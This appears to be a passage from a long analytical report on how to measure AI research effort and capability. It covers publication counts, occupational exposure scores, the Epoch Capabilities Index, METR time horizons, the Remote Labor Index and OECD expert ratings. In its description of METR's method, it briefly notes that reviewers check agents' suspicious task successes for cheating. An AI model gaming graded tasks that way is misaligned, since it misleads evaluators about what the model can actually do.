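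Niels Rogge, who works on the open-source team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, then set out to bring the site back. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, posted in 2026 under the username nielz_r, Rogge explained that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and that Rogge alone was checking the results for the time being. The agents had so far covered only high-impact papers that Rogge already knew to be state of the art, such as the reports on recent Qwen language models. In another post, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, Rogge said that the site had about 3,000 evaluation results and that models supported by Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, were being added first.

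This is a sensible way to build a useful website quickly, but the new site's counts can't be used to continue the old series. The old database already had 32,209 results in 2020, so joining the two would show benchmark research falling by about 90%. If the agents then work through the backlog, the count will rise sharply again, and neither change will reflect how much research people are doing.

The selection of papers has also changed. Researchers and volunteers added results of all kinds to the old site, including many that fell short of the record. The new one began with papers that Rogge knew to be among the best. This matters little for finding the best score but a lot for interpreting a flat curve, because failed attempts at the record are the entries most likely to be missing. Starting with the Transformers library probably also favours models that anyone can download over those that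 companies keep private.

An analyst could still connect the two series by having the agents process a sample of papers from, say, 2023, which the old site also covered. If the agents found 900 results where the old database had 300, the analyst would multiply the old figures by three. The sample would also test the old coverage much better than the 14 papers Ott and colleagues had. Each field, and perhaps each year, would need its own correction, since there is no reason to expect that the old volunteers were equally thorough everywhere.

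AI agents may well eventually make the record more complete than it has ever been, because the old site was limited by the work of reading papers, which agents can do with little human effort. But their mistakes may be harder to spot. A volunteer who misreads a table makes one error, while an agent with a faulty rule can repeat the same error in every paper with the same layout. With only one person checking, some of those errors will get through.

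It is also unclear how long the new arrangement will last. Rogge blames the original site's decline on its acquisition by Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts the archive and employs the person who runs the revival, for $12.9 billion. Nothing suggests that Nvidia plans to close the archive or the revival, but anyone who relies on the series continuing would be wise to keep a dated copy of the data.

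### When the same effort produces more papers, or fewer

Suppose a database did capture every paper, with the right benchmark and the right metric. Its count would still be a poor measure of effort if the number of papers that people publish for a given amount of work kept changing. The count is roughly

effort × papers written per unit of effort × share of papers published

and AI is likely to have changed the second term while commercial competition changes the third.

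Language models can draft text, tidy up English, write code for experiments and summarize earlier work. If a model cut the writing time to about a week, a researcher who spends two months on experiments and one on writing could publish every ten weeks instead of every thirteen, or 30% more papers a year. Some researchers would use the saved time for better experiments instead, but paper counts would almost certainly still rise.

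A company that has spent heavily on a training method may prefer not to describe it to competitors, and it doesn't need a conference paper to launch a product. A count of peer-reviewed papers leaves out the press releases and blog posts that Baack and colleagues found developers now favour, and no count includes methods that companies keep secret.

These effects can cancel out in the total and still distort everything beneath it. Imagine a year in which universities publish 20 papers on coding agents and 40 on medical imaging, while companies publish 20 on coding agents. Each topic has 40 papers. Then writing tools raise the universities' output by a quarter, and the companies stop publishing:

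| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| University papers on coding agents | 20 | 25 |
| Company papers on coding agents | 20 | 0 |
| University papers on medical imaging | 40 | 50 |
| All papers | 80 | 75 |
| Coding agents' share | 50% | 33% |

The total has hardly changed, and everybody is doing the same work as before. But coding agents' share has dropped by a third, and someone who used that share to measure research intensity would conclude that the field had turned to medicine. The figures would be the same if the companies had doubled their coding teams in the meantime. The missing papers would also seriously hamper anyone trying to predict records, because research communities that include a technology giant have been more likely to set them.

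Counting authors instead of papers reduces the distortion from writing tools that help researchers publish more, because a researcher who publishes five papers instead of four still counts once. It doesn't correct for companies that stop publishing, since their researchers drop out of the count. For those companies, an analyst would need other evidence of effort, such as staff numbers or spending on computing power.

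An archive that collects news and blog posts, such as AITopics, at least records that a company has released something. But a launch announcement for a model that hundreds of people spent a year building counts as one document, the same as a student's paper on a month's work.

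## Do publication counts agree with other measures?

Gaps in the records and false matches matter less if publication counts broadly agree with measures built from other data. Several researchers have compared the counts with internet searches, other AI exposure scores and benchmark scores.

### Documents and Google searches

Tolan and colleagues chose Google Trends, a free service that shows how often people search for a term, to check their counts of AITopics documents. They decided against patent counts because patenting habits differ between industries and a count doesn't show how good the patents are. Google Trends compares at most five terms at a time and scales them to the most popular one, but including the same control term in every query makes the results comparable.

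Across the 328 benchmarks, the rank correlation between document counts and search interest was 0.43. More than 80% of the benchmarks had a search interest of zero or close to it. Excluding those with zero raised the correlation to 0.68. Leaving them out is defensible, since a zero can mean that searches were too rare to register next to the control term. But the 0.68 applies only to benchmarks that people search for often enough to register.

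Some of this agreement may come from shared errors. If the researchers used the same names in both searches, "Netflix" would get a high value in one because people want to watch films, and in the other because documents mention the company. The two values would agree, but neither would measure how much research people do on film ratings.

Even with perfect search terms, documents and searches both measure attention. A match between a program and a Go champion produces articles and searches in the same week, and both can stay high for a benchmark that systems mastered long ago. Suppose documents and searches have a rank correlation of 0.68 with each other, and each has the same rank correlation r with what AI systems can do. These figures are mathematically consistent whenever

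r² ≤ (1 + 0.68)/2

so r could be anything from −0.92 to 0.92. The two measures would agree equally well if both tracked capability closely, if both had nothing to do with it, or if both fell as it rose.

Tolan and colleagues claimed only that the result supports AITopics as a measure of research intensity. The result also suggests that the counts reflect more than the peculiarities of one archive. But most Google users are not AI researchers, so it is better evidence about public attention than about research.

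### Three other exposure scores

Tolan and colleagues also compared their exposure scores for occupations with three earlier sets of scores.

In *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018) linked the EFF notebook's 2010–2015 benchmark trends to the abilities that occupations require, and added up the results for each occupation. They checked their estimates against the US government's 2016 update of its occupational descriptions.

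*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) counts a job as exposed to AI if the descriptions of its tasks overlap with the text of AI patents. Webb first applied the method to software and industrial robots, and found that employment and wages had fallen in the occupations it rated as highly exposed to them. This is a more demanding test than comparing the method with another index, although it used older technologies.

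Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock used a rubric to judge whether a task suits machine learning. One criterion is whether large digital datasets of inputs and matching outputs exist or could exist. Tolan and colleagues object that people may only think of a task in terms of such datasets once they are already considering AI for it.

The three scores describe American occupations, so Tolan and colleagues converted them to the International Standard Classification of Occupations before comparing ranks.

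| Score | Evidence about AI | Rank correlation with the count-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Trends in benchmark scores | 0.455 |
| Webb | Text of patents | 0.372 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Rubric for tasks | 0.307 |

All three correlations are statistically significant, but none is high. With typical data, a rank correlation of 0.455 means that two scores put about 66 of every 100 pairs of occupations in the same order. The figure is about 60 for a correlation of 0.307 and 50 for unrelated scores.

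The two scores agree well on cleaners, waiters, care workers and electrotechnology engineers. Drivers score much lower on the count-based measure than on the one by Felten and colleagues. Tolan and colleagues suggest that the EFF notebook's many tests of perception may have raised drivers' score on the Felten measure, or that their own list of tasks may have lowered it on the count-based measure by leaving out navigation.

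Publication counts correlate most closely with the score that also uses benchmarks, which gives mild support for using counts in place of scores. But the two teams used different benchmarks, years, lists of abilities and job data, and any of these differences could have raised or lowered the correlation. A better test would change only the evidence about AI.

### One index from scores and one from counts

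*Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It examines whether AI is changing the abilities, skills and knowledge that American jobs require, using two indices of exposure to AI. Both indices cover the roughly 120 requirements that the O*NET database lists for each occupation, from deductive reasoning to chemistry.

The score index uses 383 benchmarks from LLM Stats, a website that collects the results of language models:

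1. For each benchmark and each year from 2023 to 2025, take every company's best score and average them.
2. Use a language model to compare the description of each benchmark with O*NET's definition of each requirement, and link those that are closest in meaning.
3. Give each requirement the average score of the benchmarks linked to it.

The count index uses AITopics, as Tolan and colleagues did, but the searches are for job requirements instead of benchmarks:

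1. Write a search query for each requirement, with words from its definition and related expressions.
2. Count the matching documents year by year from 2011 to 2025 and keep a running total.
3. Rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1.

For both indices, Cantarella and colleagues then multiplied each requirement's value by its importance in each occupation, as rated by O*NET. This gave values for more than 74,000 pairs of requirements and occupations, which they averaged within each of 797 occupations.

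Across the combinations, the two indices have a correlation of 0.243, so either one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Across occupations, the correlation is 0.786, so either one accounts for about 62%.

The correlation of 0.243 suggests that how much people write about an ability is a poor guide to how well AI systems score on it. However, errors in the indices may make the relationship look weaker than it is. For example, the language model linked Natural2Code, a programming test, to speech recognition, and a translation benchmark to memorization. If half the variation in each index were random error, an underlying correlation of 0.49 would show up as 0.243.

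The score index also depends on how hard the benchmarks are. A requirement linked to easy tests gets a higher value than one linked to difficult tests, even if AI systems are equally good at both requirements.

#### Deductive reasoning and stamina

The five requirements with the highest average values on each index have nothing in common.

| Score index | Value | Count index | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
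| Deductive reasoning | 0.691 | Stamina | 0.600 |
| Oral comprehension | 0.430 | Speech clarity | 0.385 |
| Speech recognition | 0.367 | Originality | 0.384 |
| Active listening | 0.341 | Management of material resources | 0.381 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.330 | Control precision | 0.350 |

O*NET defines stamina as the ability to exert oneself physically for a long time without getting out of breath. Cantarella and colleagues think stamina ranks first because the count index also picks up research and news about robots and the automation of physical work. Language-model benchmarks mostly leave out physical work. The high value for control precision, which matters for operating machines, fits this explanation. But repairing, which is also physical work, has one of the lowest values on the count index.

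The search terms could be another explanation. The query for stamina matches any document that contains "stamina", "sustained performance", "exert" together with "physically", or "maintain" together with "physical activity". It would match a report that a spam filter showed sustained performance over six months, or a study of a fitness app that helps patients maintain their physical activity. Cantarella and colleagues added filters for AI, but both documents could pass them.

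Narrow queries can also lower a requirement's value on the count index. The query for philosophy and theology mostly looks for phrases such as "philosophy and theology principles", which hardly anyone writes. Sociology and anthropology ranks last, and psychology is near the bottom, although AI researchers often write about psychology. If the queries for these subjects follow the same pattern, their wording could explain the low values.

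Broad search terms can't fully explain the ranking, though. The query for memorization accepts any document containing both "recall" and "data", and recall is a standard measure of accuracy in machine learning. That query should match a very large number of papers, yet memorization is not among the top five.

The count index ranking is also uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper lists a different top five: active learning, arm–hand steadiness, deductive reasoning, mathematical reasoning, and judgment and decision making, each with the maximum value of 1. Stamina is missing from this list, and Cantarella and colleagues don't explain why. Deductive reasoning comes first on the score index in both places, so that result looks more reliable.

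#### Why the indices agree about occupations

Cantarella and colleagues attribute the jump from 0.243 to 0.786 to the smoothing effect of aggregation. If one index happens to overrate stamina and underrate psychology, the errors partly cancel in an average over 120 requirements, which makes whatever the two indices have in common easier to see.

The shared importance ratings could also produce the jump, even between indices that have nothing in common. The value for occupation o is

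(1/n) × Σⱼ wₒⱼ × eⱼ

where n is the number of requirements, wₒⱼ is the importance of requirement j in the occupation, and eⱼ is the requirement's value on the index. Each index has its own e, but both use the same w. O*NET rates every requirement separately, so some jobs have high ratings for nearly everything. Those jobs will get high values on any index built this way.

Suppose there are only four requirements. The score index gives 0.8 to reasoning and listening and 0.2 to stamina and dexterity. The count index gives 0.8 to reasoning and stamina and 0.2 to listening and dexterity. The correlation between the indices across the four requirements is zero. The table applies both indices to four occupations, using invented importance ratings from 0 to 10.

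| | Reasoning | Listening | Stamina | Dexterity | Score index | Count index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 4.20 | 4.05 |
| Firefighter | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| Office clerk | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2.60 | 1.70 |
| Dishwasher | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1.05 | 1.50 |

The surgeon's value on the score index, for example, is (9 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.2)/4, or 4.20. The occupations rank in the same order on both indices. The correlation is 0.32 across the 16 requirement-occupation pairs and 0.88 across the four occupations, although the indices are unrelated.

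The agreement in this example comes entirely from the overall level of the ratings. Tolan and colleagues scaled each occupation's needs to add up to 1, a step that Cantarella and colleagues don't describe. With that scaling, the correlation across the four occupations becomes −0.82.

This shows that shared weights could explain the 0.786, but it doesn't show that they do. The actual rankings are consistent with that explanation. Mathematicians come first and textile pressers last on both indices, and three of the five most exposed occupations are the same. It would be strange for mathematicians to top an index on which stamina is the most exposed requirement, unless the values of individual requirements had little effect on how jobs rank. But if the appendix has the right list, with deductive and mathematical reasoning at the maximum, mathematicians belong at the top and more of the agreement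 is probably real.

A simple test would be to shuffle the count index's values at random among the requirements, recalculate the occupations' values, and repeat this a thousand times. The 0.786 correlation would be strong evidence that counts and scores agree if the shuffled indices typically had a correlation near zero with the score index, but almost no evidence if they typically had one of about 0.7.

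Other exposure scores also agree about occupations. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.833 between a score for language models and a newer score by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that this newer score and one by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues mostly measure how much cognitive work a job involves. If so, two scores can agree because both separate desk jobs from manual ones, even if they make different assumptions about AI. Rai finds that Webb's patent score doesn't have this problem. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also found that Webb's score is higher for engineering and low-skill manual work, while the other two are higher for cognitive and analytical jobs.

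### Exposure scores and the use of AI at work

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares several exposure scores with the share of workers in each occupation who use generative AI for their jobs. The researchers surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked employed people whether they used generative AI for their jobs and, if so, for which tasks. By May 2026, 45% of workers used it.

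| Exposure score | Correlation with the share of workers who use AI |
|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021 version) | 0.727 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, assuming the most capable AI | 0.704 |
| Webb | 0.477 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, assuming the least capable AI | 0.212 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 0.077 |

Eloundou and colleagues estimated which tasks a language model could help people do at least twice as fast. The rubric by Brynjolfsson and colleagues does not predict the use of today's chatbots, which is unsurprising because it predates them. The correlation of 0.307 between Tolan and colleagues' score and the rubric's score is therefore very little evidence about whether Tolan and colleagues' score predicts the use of AI now.

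The score with the best result, 0.727, was adapted from one based on benchmarks. However, Felten et al. (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, changed the method by having a crowd of online raters judge how each ability relates to common AI applications. The 0.727 may therefore come more from good judgement about which abilities matter than from any information in benchmark scores. By Rai's argument, it may also reflect the fact that people use chatbots mostly for desk work. Gulati (2025), in *Benchmarking the Future of Work*, has built a score that uses benchmark progress, linked to 52 human abilities, but Bick and colleagues did not test it.

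They also did not test the count-based scores. Tolan and colleagues' count-based score need not agree with actual use just because it agrees somewhat with a score by Felten and colleagues that does. Even if the 2018 and 2021 versions of Felten and colleagues' score were identical, correlations of 0.455 and 0.727 would be consistent with any correlation from −0.28 to 0.94 between the count-based score and actual use.

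#### Why exposed workers may not use AI

Bick and colleagues used the most generous version of Eloundou's score to predict the share of workers in each occupation who use AI. The prediction for receptionists and information clerks was 54%, but the survey found that 7.6% used AI. For construction equipment operators, the prediction was 19.5% and the survey found 60.7%. Sampling error may explain some of these gaps, since the comparison included occupations with as few as 20 respondents.

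The researchers give three reasons for such gaps. A task may be hard to hand over to AI, for example because it involves confidential records. Workers may lack the skills or the incentive to use AI. Or the score may misstate what AI can do. Only the third reason counts against an exposure score as a measure of capability, and the correlation alone can't distinguish it from the other two.

Occupation explains only 17.6% of the variation in whether individual workers use AI, and the 2021 Felten score accounts for just under half of that.

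Results from Europe are mixed. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that prominent exposure scores were only weakly related to German employees' reported use of AI. Exposure alone explained 14% of the variation across occupations, while a model that also included workers' productivity relative to their pay and the cost of using AI explained almost 60%. That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers inferred the costs of using AI from data on who uses it. Henseke (2026), by contrast, found that exposure strongly predicts who uses generative AI across 35 European countries, especially among workers with more skills and more influence at work.

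#### Conversation logs

Technology companies can observe AI use directly in conversations with their chatbots. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) classified 200,000 Microsoft Copilot conversations from 2024 by the work activities they involved. They estimated how useful AI was in each occupation, taking into account how often it completed the task. Their estimates correlated strongly with Eloundou's predictions (0.73) but hardly at all with wages (0.13), whereas exposure rises with wages on Tolan and colleagues' score. Part of this difference may arise because Tomlinson and colleagues gave large occupations more weight.

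*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.640 across 756 occupations between Eloundou's score and Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, which uses Claude logs. But Anthropic counts a task only if, according to Eloundou's score, a language model could in theory do it. The two measures therefore share an input, much like the two indices by Cantarella and colleagues, and would agree to some extent whatever people used Claude for.

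Usage logs provide little evidence on whether a benchmark-related score agrees with actual use. Coverdale (2026) compared the use of Claude in the United Kingdom with a version of the Felten score for language models and found a rank correlation of 0.43. The comparison covered only 15 groups of occupations, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.75, so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to a strong one.

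Logs also reflect who uses a particular product. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those by business customers, but only 3.4% of American jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations. When Yin and Ogut estimated how AI exposure had affected employment, replacing Claude's consumer logs with its business logs and changing nothing else reversed the sign of the result.

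Classifying conversations is also difficult because the text rarely reveals the user's job. Bick and colleagues note that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing documents, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations with 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit do so as part of another task, such as writing a report. When the researchers compared their survey with the logs of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot task by task, every pair of these four sources had a correlation below 0.4. An exposure score that perfectly matched AI use in one source would therefore look like a poor predictor when tested against the other three.

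## Which measures serve better when the aim is to know capability?

An analyst who wants to know what AI systems can do has better options than counting papers or following one benchmark until it saturates. Some researchers combine many benchmarks into a single scale. Others estimate the length of the tasks AI can complete, test it on paid work, or ask experts to rate it. People still have to choose the tasks for each method, so construct validity remains a problem. But the methods have different flaws, so an analyst can check one against another.

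### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Scores on a fixed benchmark usually follow an S-curve, with slow gains at first and again near the ceiling. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #195* that this happens because the easy and hard questions on a test tend to be closer in difficulty than its makers think, so systems quickly go from failing most of them to passing most of them. A test with a much wider range of difficulty would last longer, but benchmark makers have nearly always underestimated progress.

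The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets its wide range by linking existing tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the model behind it:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The researchers estimate C and D by finding the values that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once.

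Suppose there are two tests, both with α = 1, and three models. A dash means that nobody ran the model on that test.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | – |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | – | 88% |

A model that scores 88% on a test is 2 units above the test's difficulty, and one that scores 12% is 2 units below it. If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, the old model has a capability of 0 and the middle model a capability of 2. The middle model is 2 units below the hard test, so the hard test has a difficulty of 4. The new model is 2 units above that, at 6. The old and new models have no test in common, but we can now estimate that they are 6 units apart.

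The easy test alone would soon have stopped being useful. A model at 6 would score 99.8% on it and a model at 8 almost 100%, while on the hard test they would score 88% and 98%. The scale can therefore outlast any one benchmark, as long as someone keeps adding harder tests and some models get middling scores on both the old and new tests.

In this example, only the middle model links the two tests. If leaked questions raised its score on the easy test from 73% to 88%, its true capability is 1, the hard test's difficulty is 3, and the new model's capability is 5 instead of 6. The real index has many more links, so one inflated score distorts the estimates less. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. One link is GPT-5 mini at its medium setting, which Epoch AI lists at 78% on a mock version of the AIME competition and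 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test.

#### What the index shows

Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, and scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. The points are useful only for comparing models. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had 154 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A year later, Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

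The index is also useful for studying the speed of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's own version of the index in a study of the company. It estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

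A single apparent change in the speed of progress needs support from other evidence, though. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with steady progress, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data they found a 1.95-fold acceleration, just under their threshold of 2.

#### What it assumes

The model represents capability as one number. Ho and colleagues found that this works fairly well for most benchmarks but not all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the model predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. A system that is excellent at one thing and mediocre at the rest can get a low overall score.

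The scale also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, although the questions would be the same. The newest tests probably look harder than they are, because few models do well on them yet and scores near zero contain little information about difficulty. Developers can still train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of freely downloadable models do this more aggressively. Epoch AI also runs tests itself, which reduces the effect of companies reporting only their best results.

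Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of these intervals depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ. This seems right, because the S-shaped formula defines what an equal step is, and a different formula could rank the models the same way but make recent progress look faster or slower.

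The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which are outside the index's own data. The median for individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The correlation would be high anyway because newer models do better on both measures, but that is also true of the individual benchmarks.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizons have more natural units than index points. Kwa and colleagues introduced them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization estimates it:

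1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50%.

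The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and β = 1, the agent would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon measures difficulty, though people often take it for the time an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

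#### The estimates and their error

The original paper estimated the time horizon of o3, OpenAI's leading model in spring 2025, at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In notes on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors at METR (2026) said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

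Horizon estimates depend on the tasks used and on how the results are modelled. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours, and Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

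The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also couldn't check whether stronger professionals had worked on the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time too.

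Equal growth in the time horizon may not mean equal growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. A system whose horizon goes from three to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

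#### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

The set never had many long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the large conclusions people drew from about 14 of them. It also shows how a few hard tasks can lower the fitted curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task that takes two to four hours.

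Most of the longer tasks also have estimated human times instead of measured ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Confidence intervals are wide in that range because a system that completes nearly every task has too few failures to show where its success rate crosses 50%.

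METR has since tried to extend its tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Open-ended tasks make the results more realistic, but people have to judge quality, which makes measurement slower and more subjective.

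The standard horizons apply mostly to self-contained software work that a program can grade. In its notes, METR estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. The standard horizons are also unsuitable for someone who needs high reliability. Estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in every range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could reach 99%, so every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

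### Testing AI on real work

The most direct evidence of whether AI can do a job comes from giving it some of that job's work. The Remote Labor Index does this with paid freelance projects in fields such as design, animation, architecture and data analysis. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. People then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's work.

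Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, when the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These scores are easier to interpret than ECI points because each success is a project someone had been willing to pay for.

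The index covers only some remote work, so a score on it is not the share of all remote work that AI can do. Its projects exclude work that requires talking to the client, belonging to a team or being physically present, which rules out tutoring and project management. Even in graphic design, a freelancer may spend much of the time finding out what the client wants, but the index's projects come with that already written down. A project that needs ten minutes of corrections also scores the same as a useless one. A client might well pay for the first, so the index can understate how helpful AI is to people who work alongside it.

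Human judges recognize good work better than an automatic test does, but they are slow and expensive and may disagree. Because the projects are fixed, developers may also start training models for similar ones, as they have with other benchmarks.

#### Work inside AI companies

Companies can also record how AI does on their own employees' tasks, where nobody has tidied up the work in advance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks by themselves:

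| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months. In October, the success rate was only 11 percentage points lower for tasks twice as long, whereas the kind of work made a much larger difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code to run finished models, a difference that a single time horizon would not show.

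In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such data contradict the horizons people infer from benchmarks. Where METR has no measurements, some forecasters extrapolate from the ECI, assuming that the horizon doubles with about every five points. At an 80% success rate, Naam calculates horizons of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data and nine minutes from Google's. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

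This is a serious problem for the extrapolations, but the two sets of times are measured differently. METR's professionals start with little knowledge of the code, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If so, this alone could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. The gap is also larger at an 80% success rate than it would be at 50%, since OpenAI's agents completed almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

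Company data are biased because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. The success rate will understate the agents' improvement if researchers give them harder or vaguer tasks as they improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid tasks on which agents fail. The Remote Labor Index avoids this bias by using a fixed set of tasks, so it is better for comparing models, while company data are better for finding out what happens in practice.

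### Asking experts

Some abilities have few good tests. To cover them in its AI Capability Indicators, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, asks experts to weigh whatever evidence exists. The indicators, first published in June 2025, have nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and learning, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence.

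Each scale has five levels that describe in words what a system can do, with level 5 equivalent to human ability. Experts in AI and psychology wrote the descriptions, reviewed benchmark results and other research, and chose the level that best matched the systems of late 2024, which was 2 or 3 on every scale. To update a rating, experts have to review newer evidence and decide whether systems now fit the next description. The OECD issued the first version as a beta and invited researchers to comment.

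A policymaker can read these descriptions without knowing what any benchmark contains. The indicators also cover social interaction and metacognition, for which Tolan and colleagues found almost no benchmarks. But five levels are too few to show most year-to-year progress. The step from level 2 to 3 may differ in size from the step from 3 to 4, so averaging the nine ratings would make little sense. The ratings also go out of date quickly, and those for late 2024 predate every model whose time horizon appears above except GPT-4.

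Expert ratings can be much more detailed for a single occupation. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of an AI research company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI's researchers wanted to avoid extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. An analyst can use the list to see which parts of a job a better benchmark score covers. The researchers gave the ratings themselves and call them "quite subjective". Independent ratings by several people, published with their disagreements, would be more convincing.

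### What publication counts are good for

Publication counts are useful to a funder who wants to know what researchers are working on, and none of these measures is much help with that. The decline in papers that use ImageNet, for instance, was good evidence that vision researchers had turned to other tests.

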